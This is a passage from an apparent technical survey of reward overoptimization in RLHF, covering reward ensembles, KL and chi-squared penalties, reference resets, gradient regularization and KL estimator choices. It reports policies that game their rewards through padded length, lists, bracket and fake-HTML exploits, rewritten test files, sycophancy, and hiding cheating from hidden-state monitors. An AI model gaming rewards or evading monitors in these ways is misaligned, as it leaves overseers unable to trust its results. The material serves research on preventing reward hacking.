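| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The chi-squared penalty performs nearly perfectly over a wide range of strengths, but a KL penalty with β = 0.14 also reaches 0.47. Huang and colleagues need a more complex example to show that sometimes no single β makes the KL penalty competitive.

The same caution slows learning when a rare response deserves its high reward. Suppose a correct proof has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. At β = 0.1, the KL optimum produces the proof about 2% of the time, and the chi-squared optimum produces it about once in 90,000 attempts.

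## Do reward ensembles protect against errors their members share?

Unlike a KL or chi-squared penalty, a reward ensemble can distinguish a rare correct proof from an equally rare exploit if its members score the exploit differently. In experiments since 2023, however, ensemble members have made many of the same mistakes.

### The first experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in the random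 seed for fine-tuning, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, using the ensemble's minimum score or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean led to no overoptimization, with or without flipped labels. Using the mean alone worked with clean labels but led to overoptimization with flipped ones. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles achieved higher true reward than the average single member, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

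Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of strength 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of true reward. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty 20 times as strong, and the policy ended up clearly worse.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed during training. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. So the members disagreed about some of the responses that exploited the mean, and an ensemble can catch that kind of error.

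The design favored ensembles in one respect, because randomly flipped labels contain no pattern of error for every member to learn, while human comparisons do.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for dialogue and summarization, and varied the ensemble members more. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 resulting reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but they diverged on responses that optimization had selected. When one of the largest models was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21. The rise was 1.96 when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 when scored by those from other runs. Models with a common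 pretraining run therefore shared more of their overestimates.

Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs also chose better summaries. When the members' scores were averaged, the ensembles' choices beat the starting model's summaries 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for single reward models. Taking the minimum score instead gave 88.3%. The judge was a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same human data, so it may have shared some errors with the ensembles. Judging with PaLM 2, which was not fine-tuned on that data, revealed more overoptimization in the reinforcement-learning runs.

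### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five ways in which policies drifted far from the human data even when trained with the more varied ensembles. In dialogue, about half of the policy's answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the comparison data. Summaries doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the source also doubled. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because making fewer claims leaves fewer chances for error.

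Their explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far away, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, suppose five members have learned to add 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 to the score for each extra token. For a response 300 tokens longer than usual, the bonuses range from 2.4 to 3.6. Taking the minimum still adds 2.4 to the score. The variance of the bonuses is 0.18. Subtracting half of it, the weight that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n sampling, lowers the average bonus from 3 to 2.91. Under that rule, the score keeps rising with length until a response is 5,000 tokens longer than usual.

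More varied members might have different slopes, or even slopes of opposite sign, and the pretrained model is one source of variation. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every token in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference was already present in the pretrained models and persisted through a good deal of preference training. An ensemble built on a single pretrained model can't average out that model's biases.

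Ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed seem to offer little that designs needing fewer resources can't match. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three scoring layers reached a true reward similar to that of three separate reward models. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, merged several specialized components into one reward model. The merged model generally produced a higher true reward than four-member ensembles, but that reward still declined after its peak.

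### What averaging removes

Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since worked out when averaging an ensemble should help, treating its members as independent draws from a distribution of possible training runs. As the number of members n grows, the ensemble's mean approaches the average reward over all such runs. The true reward of the KL-optimal policy approaches what optimizing that average would produce, with a gap that shrinks as one over the square root of n. If the errors average to zero for every response, the limit is the policy that training on the true reward would give. A bias shared by the runs remains in the average, so the ensemble still converges, but to the policy for the biased reward.

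In the three-response example, suppose half of all training runs score the exploit correctly at −1 and the other half score it at 3. With β = 0.5, a single reward model gives a true reward of 0.92 if it scores the exploit correctly and 0.05 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.48. A very large ensemble scores the exploit at 1 and gives a true reward of 0.89. It still overrates the exploit by 2, but that is too little to overcome the reference model's odds of 60 to 1 against the exploit. Adding members wouldn't help if every run scored the exploit at 3.

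The theorem is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because its proof contains a constant that can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β when rewards lie between −M and M. For M = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion. The paper reports no ensemble experiments.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error explicitly. In their simplest model, member j's error on a response is c + u_j, where c is common to all members and the u_j are independent. With J members, the error of the mean has variance

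Var(c) + Var(u)/J

while the average disagreement among the members is

(J − 1)/J · Var(u)

Adding members shrinks only the individual part, and disagreement contains no trace of the common part.

They then bound what a search can exploit. Suppose a developer draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the mean's error has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, the chosen response's score overstates its true reward, on average, by at most

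b + √(2v · log K)

Here b is any error that applies equally to every response to the prompt. It doesn't affect which response is chosen, so it doesn't appear in the bound on lost quality. On average, the chosen response falls short of the best one drawn by at most 2√(2v · log K).

Suppose each member's error has variance 1, half of it shared by all members, and b is zero. With K = 1,000 responses, the bound on overstatement is 3.72 for one member, 2.94 for four and 2.63 for an unlimited number. With a million responses, the bound for an unlimited number of members is 3.72, the same as for one member with a thousand.

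Afrin and Shihab tested five real reward models on school mathematics problems, using them to choose among 32 answers per problem from a very small language model. The ensemble's mean chose a correct answer for 10% of problems, and no other scoring rule was reliably better or worse. Ensembles of five chose correctly about 3 percentage points more often than single members and overrated the answers they chose by less. The small model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so these differences are based on few correct answers.

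### A panel of unrelated models

Models from different developers might share fewer errors than copies of one model. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this in training. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved school mathematics problems, and an evaluator model read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability of "Yes". When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Much later in training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions were by then full of repeated answers and empty assurances that the conclusion was the only logical one.

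The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging log-probabilities is fairly cautious, because one evaluator that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1% lowers the reward by 1.7 even if the other three give it a probability of 100%. The policy still found templates that most of the evaluators rated highly. The training objective had no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small one would have prevented the collapse, as it did for Coste and colleagues.

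A little outside information did prevent it. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the evaluation prompts contained the correct answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

Results with judges that grade against a written rubric are more favourable, but only where the judges disagree. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judges. The model scored 0.338 on a health benchmark with DeepSeek alone, 0.296 with Gemini alone and 0.307 with their average. The score rose to 0.347 when they ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the two judges disagreed most.

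Training with any one of the four judges alone, however, made the policy's responses much longer, raising the average from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742. A disagreement rule can do little to correct this when every judge favours length. Adding a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge cut the average from 3,869 characters to 1,815 with no loss of quality.

Experimenters can also miss shared errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, describes a policy trained against judges that reason before grading. The policy also fooled the gold judge meant to measure its true reward, and it won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

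### What an ensemble and a KL penalty each contribute

An earlier result relates ensembles and KL penalties in one formula. If reward errors are sub-Gaussian with standard deviation σ, they account for at most σ · √(2 · KL(π, π₀)) of the average proxy reward. Averaging an ensemble lowers σ, and a KL penalty lowers KL(π, π₀).

Suppose again that half of each member's error variance is common. Five members then reduce σ by 23%. A KL penalty that cuts the divergence by 40% would lower the limit on the error's effect by the same proportion, but it would also lower the limit on how much the true reward can improve, which the ensemble does not change. However, even an infinitely large ensemble reduces σ by only 29%, while a strong enough KL penalty can bring the effect of any such error, shared or not, arbitrarily close to zero.

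Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiments show both effects. The table gives the larger T5 judge's average score for policies trained with the smallest reward models, using the mean for each ensemble.

| KL penalty strength | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
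| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

With a strong KL penalty, the policy hardly moves and the choice of reward model makes almost no difference. The ensemble of pretraining seeds allowed a penalty half as strong as the single model's best setting, and the policy scored higher. With the penalty at 0.025, the policy lost much of that gain even with this ensemble. An ensemble can thus justify a weaker penalty, but these results don't support dropping it.

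### Measuring shared errors before training

A developer can't detect shared errors from the members' scores alone and needs some outside evidence of quality. If all five members score list-formatted answers highly, lists may be better, or all five may be biased towards them. Afrin and Shihab prove the general point by showing that adding any amount to a response's true reward and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

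With labelled examples, the simplest measure is the average correlation φ between members' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts it into an effective number of independent members:

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human labels. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise this number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On a task closer to reward modelling, choosing the better of two responses, the equivalent number of independent models was 2.0.

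Picking members from different developers helps less than the correlations suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

In one set of tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that each err 20% of the time, that change would reduce joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% would reduce joint errors to 6.8%. The measured rate of joint errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

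Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check that needs no labels. They test both models on a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check gives only a lower bound on shared errors, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one are still consistent.

If a developer measures each member's error against the same noisy estimate of quality, the noise enters every error and looks like a shared mistake. Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two estimates with unrelated noise, such as an exact checker and a human rating. The noise then drops out of the covariance between errors measured against one estimate and errors measured against the other. Two language models are a poor choice of estimators because their errors may be related. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based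 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three models to detect exploits and checks the panel against human labels for the same reason.

The average correlation between members' errors can be low even when they share the errors that matter most. Suppose five members have independent errors with variance 1, except that all of them overrate one response in 1,000 by 4. This raises the correlation to only about 0.016, and the ensemble appears equivalent to 4.7 independent members. Yet best-of-1,000 sampling would draw at least one such response 63% of the time and would often choose it. The test set should therefore include responses selected by optimization. A developer can ask people to rate the best-of-n responses chosen by the ensemble, then check whether all the members overrated the same ones.

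## Do methods with the same optimum train to the same model?

Training runs seldom reach the optimum of their objective, so two methods with the same optimum may produce different models. If those models were still equally good, developers could decide which methods are interchangeable by comparing their optima algebraically. The most direct test so far compares weakening a KL penalty with changing its reference model during training.

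### Resetting the reference model

A reference reset replaces the reference model with the current policy, and training then continues with the same β. Suppose training converges before each reset. The first stage gives the policy π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which becomes the reference for the second stage, and the second stage multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β) again. After i stages the policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(i · r(y)/β) / Z

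This is also the optimum for the original reference model with a penalty of strength β/i. In the three-response example, two stages at β = 1 end at the optimum for β = 0.5, where the true reward is 0.05. By this reasoning, a weaker penalty would achieve the same result as resets.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, tests this on summaries of Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons and measured the true reward. The researchers trained four models with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's summary above a reference summary.

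| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, none of the six fixed regularization strengths tested between 0.03 and 0.08 matched the resets. Only the larger Qwen model did as well with a fixed reference as with resets.

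They also compared a run with β = 0.3 and resets to a run with β = 0.06 and no resets. The two should share an optimum after five stages. At about that point, their proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the true reward was much higher with resets. The two runs therefore can't both have reached a shared optimum.

The schedule that keeps the original reference and lowers β to β/i in stage i has the same optimum as resets at every stage. It clearly beat a fixed β but did worse than the resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to where the penalty pulls the policy during a stage. With resets, the penalty pulls it towards the policy from the end of the previous stage, while under the schedule it pulls towards the original model.

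Resets made little difference to DPO, lowering the win rate from 45.9% to 45.5% for Pythia 1B and raising it from 71.6% to 73.4% for the larger Qwen model. The researchers suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets help by leading training to flat optima, where small changes to the policy's parameters hardly change the average proxy reward. During the Pythia 1B run, they tracked gradient size, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's loss on comparisons between the policy's own responses. After each reset, the gradient jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, all three measures fell, so the next stage began with a proxy that was more accurate on the policy's current responses. Longer stages worked better but required more computation.

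Their theoretical argument connects flatness to accuracy. At a flat optimum, a small change to the parameters makes little difference to the proxy reward. If small changes to the parameters amount to small changes in the responses, similar responses must usually have similar proxy rewards. The argument also assumes that the true reward changes gradually, so if two similar responses have very different proxy rewards, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them.

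The last step gives a bound. Suppose the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most D, and a fraction p of the policy's response pairs are similar but have proxy rewards more than K apart, where K is larger than D. The proxy's average loss on comparisons then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · p

For D = 0.5, K = 3 and p = 0.1, this is about 0.02, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from random guessing.

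The proof treats responses as normally distributed points in a continuous space, but text is made of discrete tokens. It also assumes that the true reward changes gradually with the distance between responses. Ordinary textual similarity can't serve as that distance in mathematics, because changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The researchers suggest a distance based on meaning, but concede that the true reward in reasoning tasks may violate the assumption anyway.

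Even if the assumptions hold, the argument shows only that sharp optima involve errors, and flat ones may involve them too. Ackermann and colleagues warn that favouring flatness could lead a policy to a flat but incorrect optimum, where a small gradient would be misleading, though they did not see this happen. Length bias could be such an error, since a bonus of 0.01 per token never makes a large difference in reward between similar responses. A policy that always gave the same exploit would also have a gradient of zero, because every sampled response would earn exactly the average reward.

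### Penalizing the gradient directly

Gradient regularization aims for flat optima without resets. With J for the average proxy reward, training maximizes

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and γ sets the strength. Computing the penalty's effect exactly would be expensive. The code instead shifts the parameters slightly along the gradient, computes the gradient again on the same responses and uses the difference. In one set-up this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

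Like the energy-loss penalty, this one depends on more than the probabilities of responses, so it can't be folded into a reference distribution.

Ackermann and colleagues tested it on AlpacaFarm with Qwen2.5 models, tuning the strength of each method and using early stopping in every run. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the comparisons for the reward model and judged the final responses against reference responses.

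| Regularizer | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

They repeated the whole procedure twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gradient regularization again did best in one repetition. In the other, which had the most accurate reward model, resets won 42.4% of comparisons, gradient regularization 40.2% and the KL penalty 38.5%.

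The differences were larger when a language model graded answers to school math problems from GSM8K. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5 for correctness. The policy in the table below was the same size as the judge and started at 37.5% accuracy.

| Source of the correctness reward | No regularizer | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
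|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a regularizer, policies learned to exploit the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. In a run with a smaller policy, the gradient grew as this exploitation began.

These comparisons are less fair to the KL penalty than the AlpacaFarm ones, because the researchers didn't tune β or γ for the mathematics tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter results also come from single runs. But under the model judge, the methods ranked in the same order for the smaller policy, which was trained with three random seeds. Their accuracies were 20.7%, 24.2% and 41.0%.

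### When prompts share parameters

Training can also depart from the KL optimum because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one prompt may also do so on others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues measured this effect in a task small enough that they could compute every response's probability exactly.

A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answers 64 prompts, each asking for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, by choosing one of the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. For each prompt, the checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, without changing the number of errors in the checker.

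Before reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy was 44.1%, and wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted responses, averaged over prompts. The filter property keeps this share at 12.8% at the KL optimum for every β. Ordinary training without a KL penalty lowered the share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all prompts accepted the same wrong answer, training raised the share to 16.0%, and accuracy reached 84.0%.

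The explanation is that every prompt pushes on the same parameters. A prompt that accepts a wrong answer pushes its probability up, and a prompt that rejects it pushes its probability down, with more force the more often the model gives that answer there. In the simplest version of the theory, the combined push has the sign of

(share of prompts that accept the wrong answer) − (policy's average pass rate)

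An answer accepted on a quarter of prompts would thus lose probability once the policy passes more than 25% of the time. Since the pass rate rises during training, the same answer can gain probability early and lose it later. This formula leaves out other effects of about the same size, so it doesn't give the exact threshold between suppression and amplification.

To confirm the role of parameter sharing, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, with all copies starting from the same parameters. The share of wrong answers then hardly depended on how many prompts had the same accepted answer.

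The main experiment gives stronger evidence for suppression than for amplification. With a universal wrong answer, the final share of wrong answers ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs, and the median was below the starting value. At triple the learning rate, all ten runs amplified the universal answer, by 60 percentage points on average, while all ten still suppressed answers accepted on one prompt. At even higher rates, training amplified both kinds.

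A KL penalty moved training back towards the filter property but made the model less accurate. In the condition where each wrong answer was acceptable on one prompt, raising β to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers among accepted responses to its starting value of 12.8% and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. That share limits accuracy to about 0.87. The rest of the loss comes from answers that the checker rejects but the model still gives because of the penalty. The penalty would help in this respect only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers were better than the mix that training would reach without it.

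Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a checker that accepted two wrong answers for every prompt, one shared by all prompts and one specific to each. One repair removed the shared answer, and the other removed all the prompt-specific ones. Each repair eliminated 64 errors, but accuracy was higher with the first, by 8 points at the standard learning rate and 38 points at the larger one.

The model is tiny, and the researchers taught it the wrong answers before reinforcement learning instead of letting it discover them. They suggest that sharing may explain why Khalifa and colleagues' models increasingly rewrote the test file, a trick that works on every puzzle, but they haven't tested this on those models.

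### The KL penalty is several methods in code

Training code can't sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the KL divergence from samples. With ρ for the probability ratio π(y)/π₀(y), the common estimators are

k₁ = log ρ

k₂ = ½ · (log ρ)²

k₃ = 1/ρ − 1 + log ρ

k₁ and k₃ both equal the KL divergence when averaged over the policy's responses, and k₃ usually varies less from sample to sample. But *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) points out that a good estimate of the divergence can be a poor penalty. Training uses the gradient, which also depends on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward as a fixed number or adds it to the training loss and differentiates it.

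The table shows the force with which each combination pushes down the log-probability of a response that has become 100 times as likely as under the reference model, and of one that has become 1/100 as likely. A negative number means that the combination pushes the probability up.

| Estimator and place | Force | 100 times as likely | 100 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward | log ρ | 4.6 | −4.6 |
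| k₂ in the loss | log ρ | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| k₃ in the loss | 1 − 1/ρ | 0.99 | −99 |
| k₁ in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k₃ in the reward | 1/ρ − 1 + log ρ | 3.6 | 94.4 |

Putting k₁ in the reward, as PPO usually does, gives the correct gradient of the KL divergence, and so does putting k₂ in the loss. Putting k₁ in the loss gives every response's log-probability gradient the same weight, so the term averages to zero and adds only noise. Putting k₃ in the reward most strongly lowers the probability of responses that have already become rare.

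GRPO puts k₃ in the loss. The force then never exceeds 1, so the penalty does little to limit an exploit that is far more common than under the reference model. If each response is a single token, the penalty's gradient is that of the swapped divergence KL(π₀, π), the same kind of penalty as a supervised loss on the reference model's responses. In the three-response example at β = 1, its optimum gives the exploit a probability of 0.57 and has a true reward of −0.28, compared with 0.09 and 0.64 under the correct KL penalty.

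*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports incorrect gradients of this kind in a number of open-source projects and papers. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four of the combinations on competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training with k₃ in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried. Training with k₁ in the loss was sometimes unstable and otherwise resembled training with no penalty, as Liu and colleagues also observed with a smaller model.

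The other two combinations were stable, but k₁ in the reward outperformed k₃ in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. A rule scored the answers in these runs by comparing them with the correct ones, so the results provide little evidence about overoptimization.

The choice of estimator also complicates the reset experiment. Ackermann and colleagues put the default KL term from TRL, a widely used training library, in the loss. For GRPO, that term is normally k₃. The proof that resets share an optimum with a weaker penalty assumes the correct KL gradient, which k₃ in the loss does not give, so the two optima differ. In the three-response example, two stages at β = 2 end with a true reward of −0.05, while a single stage at β = 1 ends at −0.28.

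Some of the advantage of resets may therefore come from a different optimum rather than a different route to the same one. Repeating the comparison with k₁ in the reward would separate the two explanations. An earlier project, ProRL, used reference resets for reasoning models. According to Liu and colleagues, it put k₂ in the loss, which gives the correct gradient.

### Training without a KL penalty

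The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that large open training systems have converged on omitting the KL penalty to the initial model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model trained largely on verifiable rewards, says that removing the penalty allows freer updates and caused neither overoptimization nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because the policy and reference model didn't both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

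Without the penalty, the remaining constraints mostly limit how fast the policy changes. PPO and GRPO compare each token's current probability with its probability under the recent policy that generated the response. Once the ratio of the two leaves a set range, clipping removes the incentive to move it further. The range is often wider for increases than for decreases, and *MiMo-V2.6* uses four bounds, two for responses that scored above average and two for the rest.

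Clipping doesn't keep the policy near its starting point. Even if each round of training could raise a token's probability by at most 20%, fifty rounds could raise it about 9,000-fold. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of training with unreliable checkers, finds that clipping has no effect on the main course of training when the steps are small enough. The total drift then depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how soon the sampled responses all get the same reward.

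Clipping and a KL penalty also prevent different kinds of instability. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), training without clipping or probability ratios collapsed within about 180 steps, and a strong KL penalty stabilized it. But in another experiment, where each batch of responses came from the current policy, a KL penalty of strength 0.001 didn't prevent a collapse around step 900. The paper suggests that a KL penalty limits the average departure from the reference model but can't stop individual samples from causing very large updates.

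Delays between generating responses and training on them also cause problems, because the responses then come from an outdated policy. Shah and colleagues found that a small KL penalty to the initial model, with k₁ in the reward or k₃ in the loss, stabilized such training where it was otherwise unstable. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) replaces the penalty to the initial model with a proximal KL term.

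A policy can train stably and still exploit a faulty reward, so success without a KL penalty on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to every reward. In the GSM8K experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, removing the penalty made almost no difference when a rule checked the answers, but it made accuracy collapse when a model judged them.

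## What a unified account predicts about failures

The contrast between rule-checked and model-judged answers on GSM8K suggests that how much a regularizer helps depends on how the reward is wrong. One account that fits the results so far describes each regularizer by what information it uses about the reward's errors, how steeply its penalty rises, and how it changes the path of training. This account is this report's own synthesis, not a published theory, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

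### Three properties of a regularizer

A regularizer can treat responses differently only if they differ in the information it uses. A KL penalty uses only the reference model's probabilities. A length penalty adds a count of tokens, an ensemble adds the disagreement among reward models, and hidden-state penalties add activations from the policy or the reward model. Early stopping adds whatever signal the developer uses to decide when to stop. An entropy bonus adds no information about errors.

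Steepness matters most for rare responses with enormous scores, where a chi-squared penalty rises much faster than a KL penalty.

The same information can prevent cheating or fail to, depending on where it enters training. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares two uses of monitors that detect cheating from a model's hidden states. Using the monitors to adjust the reward kept cheating near zero in all three runs. Putting them directly into the training loss mostly stopped working as training continued, probably because the model can lower that loss by changing its hidden states while still cheating.

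### Forecasting a fall before training

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a formula for how much the true reward R changes when training reaches the KL optimum for a proxy r:

change in true reward = Cov₀(R(y), exp(r(y)/β)/Z)

The covariance is over the reference model's responses. The result follows because the optimal policy gives each response exp(r(y)/β)/Z times as often as the reference model does, so its average true reward is the average of the product of R and this weight over the reference model's responses. The weight averages one over these responses, so subtracting the reference model's average true reward leaves the covariance of R and the weight.

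In the earlier example, the reference model produces a helpful response, a bland one or an exploit, and the exploit makes up 1% of its responses. At β = 0.5, their weights are 0.83, 0.11 and 46, respectively. The covariance between weight and true reward is −0.54, so the true reward falls from 0.59 to 0.05. At β = 1.45, the covariance is +0.08.

The formula doesn't require a trained policy, so a developer can sample responses from the reference model, score them with the proxy, ask people to rate them, and compute a forecast for every β from the same sample. Where the forecast is negative, training to the optimum would do harm. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were typically enough to estimate the gain in proxy reward, though weak penalties needed more. They didn't test forecasts of true reward under a faulty proxy. Their printed estimator also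 swaps the two rewards in one term, which has no effect when the rewards are the same but would need correcting for this use.

The forecast works only if the sample contains the exploit. In the example, a sample of 100 responses contains no exploit 37% of the time, and the forecast true reward is then about 0.92 instead of 0.05. If the exploit had a probability of one in a million, even a sample of 1,000 responses would almost always miss it.

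A related prediction has passed an experimental test. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) considers agreement with a user's false belief in place of the true reward. At the KL optimum, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. When the penalty is strong, this condition reduces to agreeing responses having the higher average reward.

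For each prompt, researchers generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Under best-of-n sampling, agreement rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others. The difference in average reward thus predicted whether agreement would rise or fall, although the test used selection among samples rather than training.

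When the penalty is weak, a type of response can become more common even if its average reward is lower. Suppose corrections always score 1, while agreeing responses score 0 except for one in 100 that scores 5. At β = 1, the average of exp(r/β) is 2.7 for corrections and 2.5 for agreement, so agreement becomes slightly less common. At β = 0.5, the averages are 7.4 and 221, so agreement becomes far more common.

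### The same average score with and without disagreement

These forecasts need someone to label the responses. An ensemble needs no new labels, but it helps only if its members disagree in the right places. Suppose two reward models score the exploit 5 and 1, and both score the other responses as before. Their mean is 3, so averaging leaves the true reward at 0.05 when β = 0.5. The pessimistic formula of Hahami and colleagues, with τ also set to 0.5, gives the exploit a score of

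−0.5 · log((exp(−10) + exp(−2))/2) ≈ 1.35

The optimal policy now produces the exploit 3% of the time instead of 46%, and the true reward recovers to 0.86. If both models give the exploit a score of 3, its pessimistic score is also 3 and the optimal policy does not change.

### Five kinds of error

The table applies the account to five kinds of error:

- The exploit is already common in the reference model.
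- The exploit is rare, and the proxy overrates it enormously.
- The error follows a feature that the developer knows about, such as length.
- Every available evaluator makes the same error.
- The error is flat, meaning that the proxy overrates similar responses by similar amounts, so a small gradient gives no warning.

One error can belong to several kinds. Length bias, for example, is often both flat and shared. In the table, "experiment" means someone has measured the effect, "derived" means it follows from the mathematics or a worked example, and "untested" means neither applies.

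| Method | Already common | Rare and extreme | Tied to length | Shared by all evaluators | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
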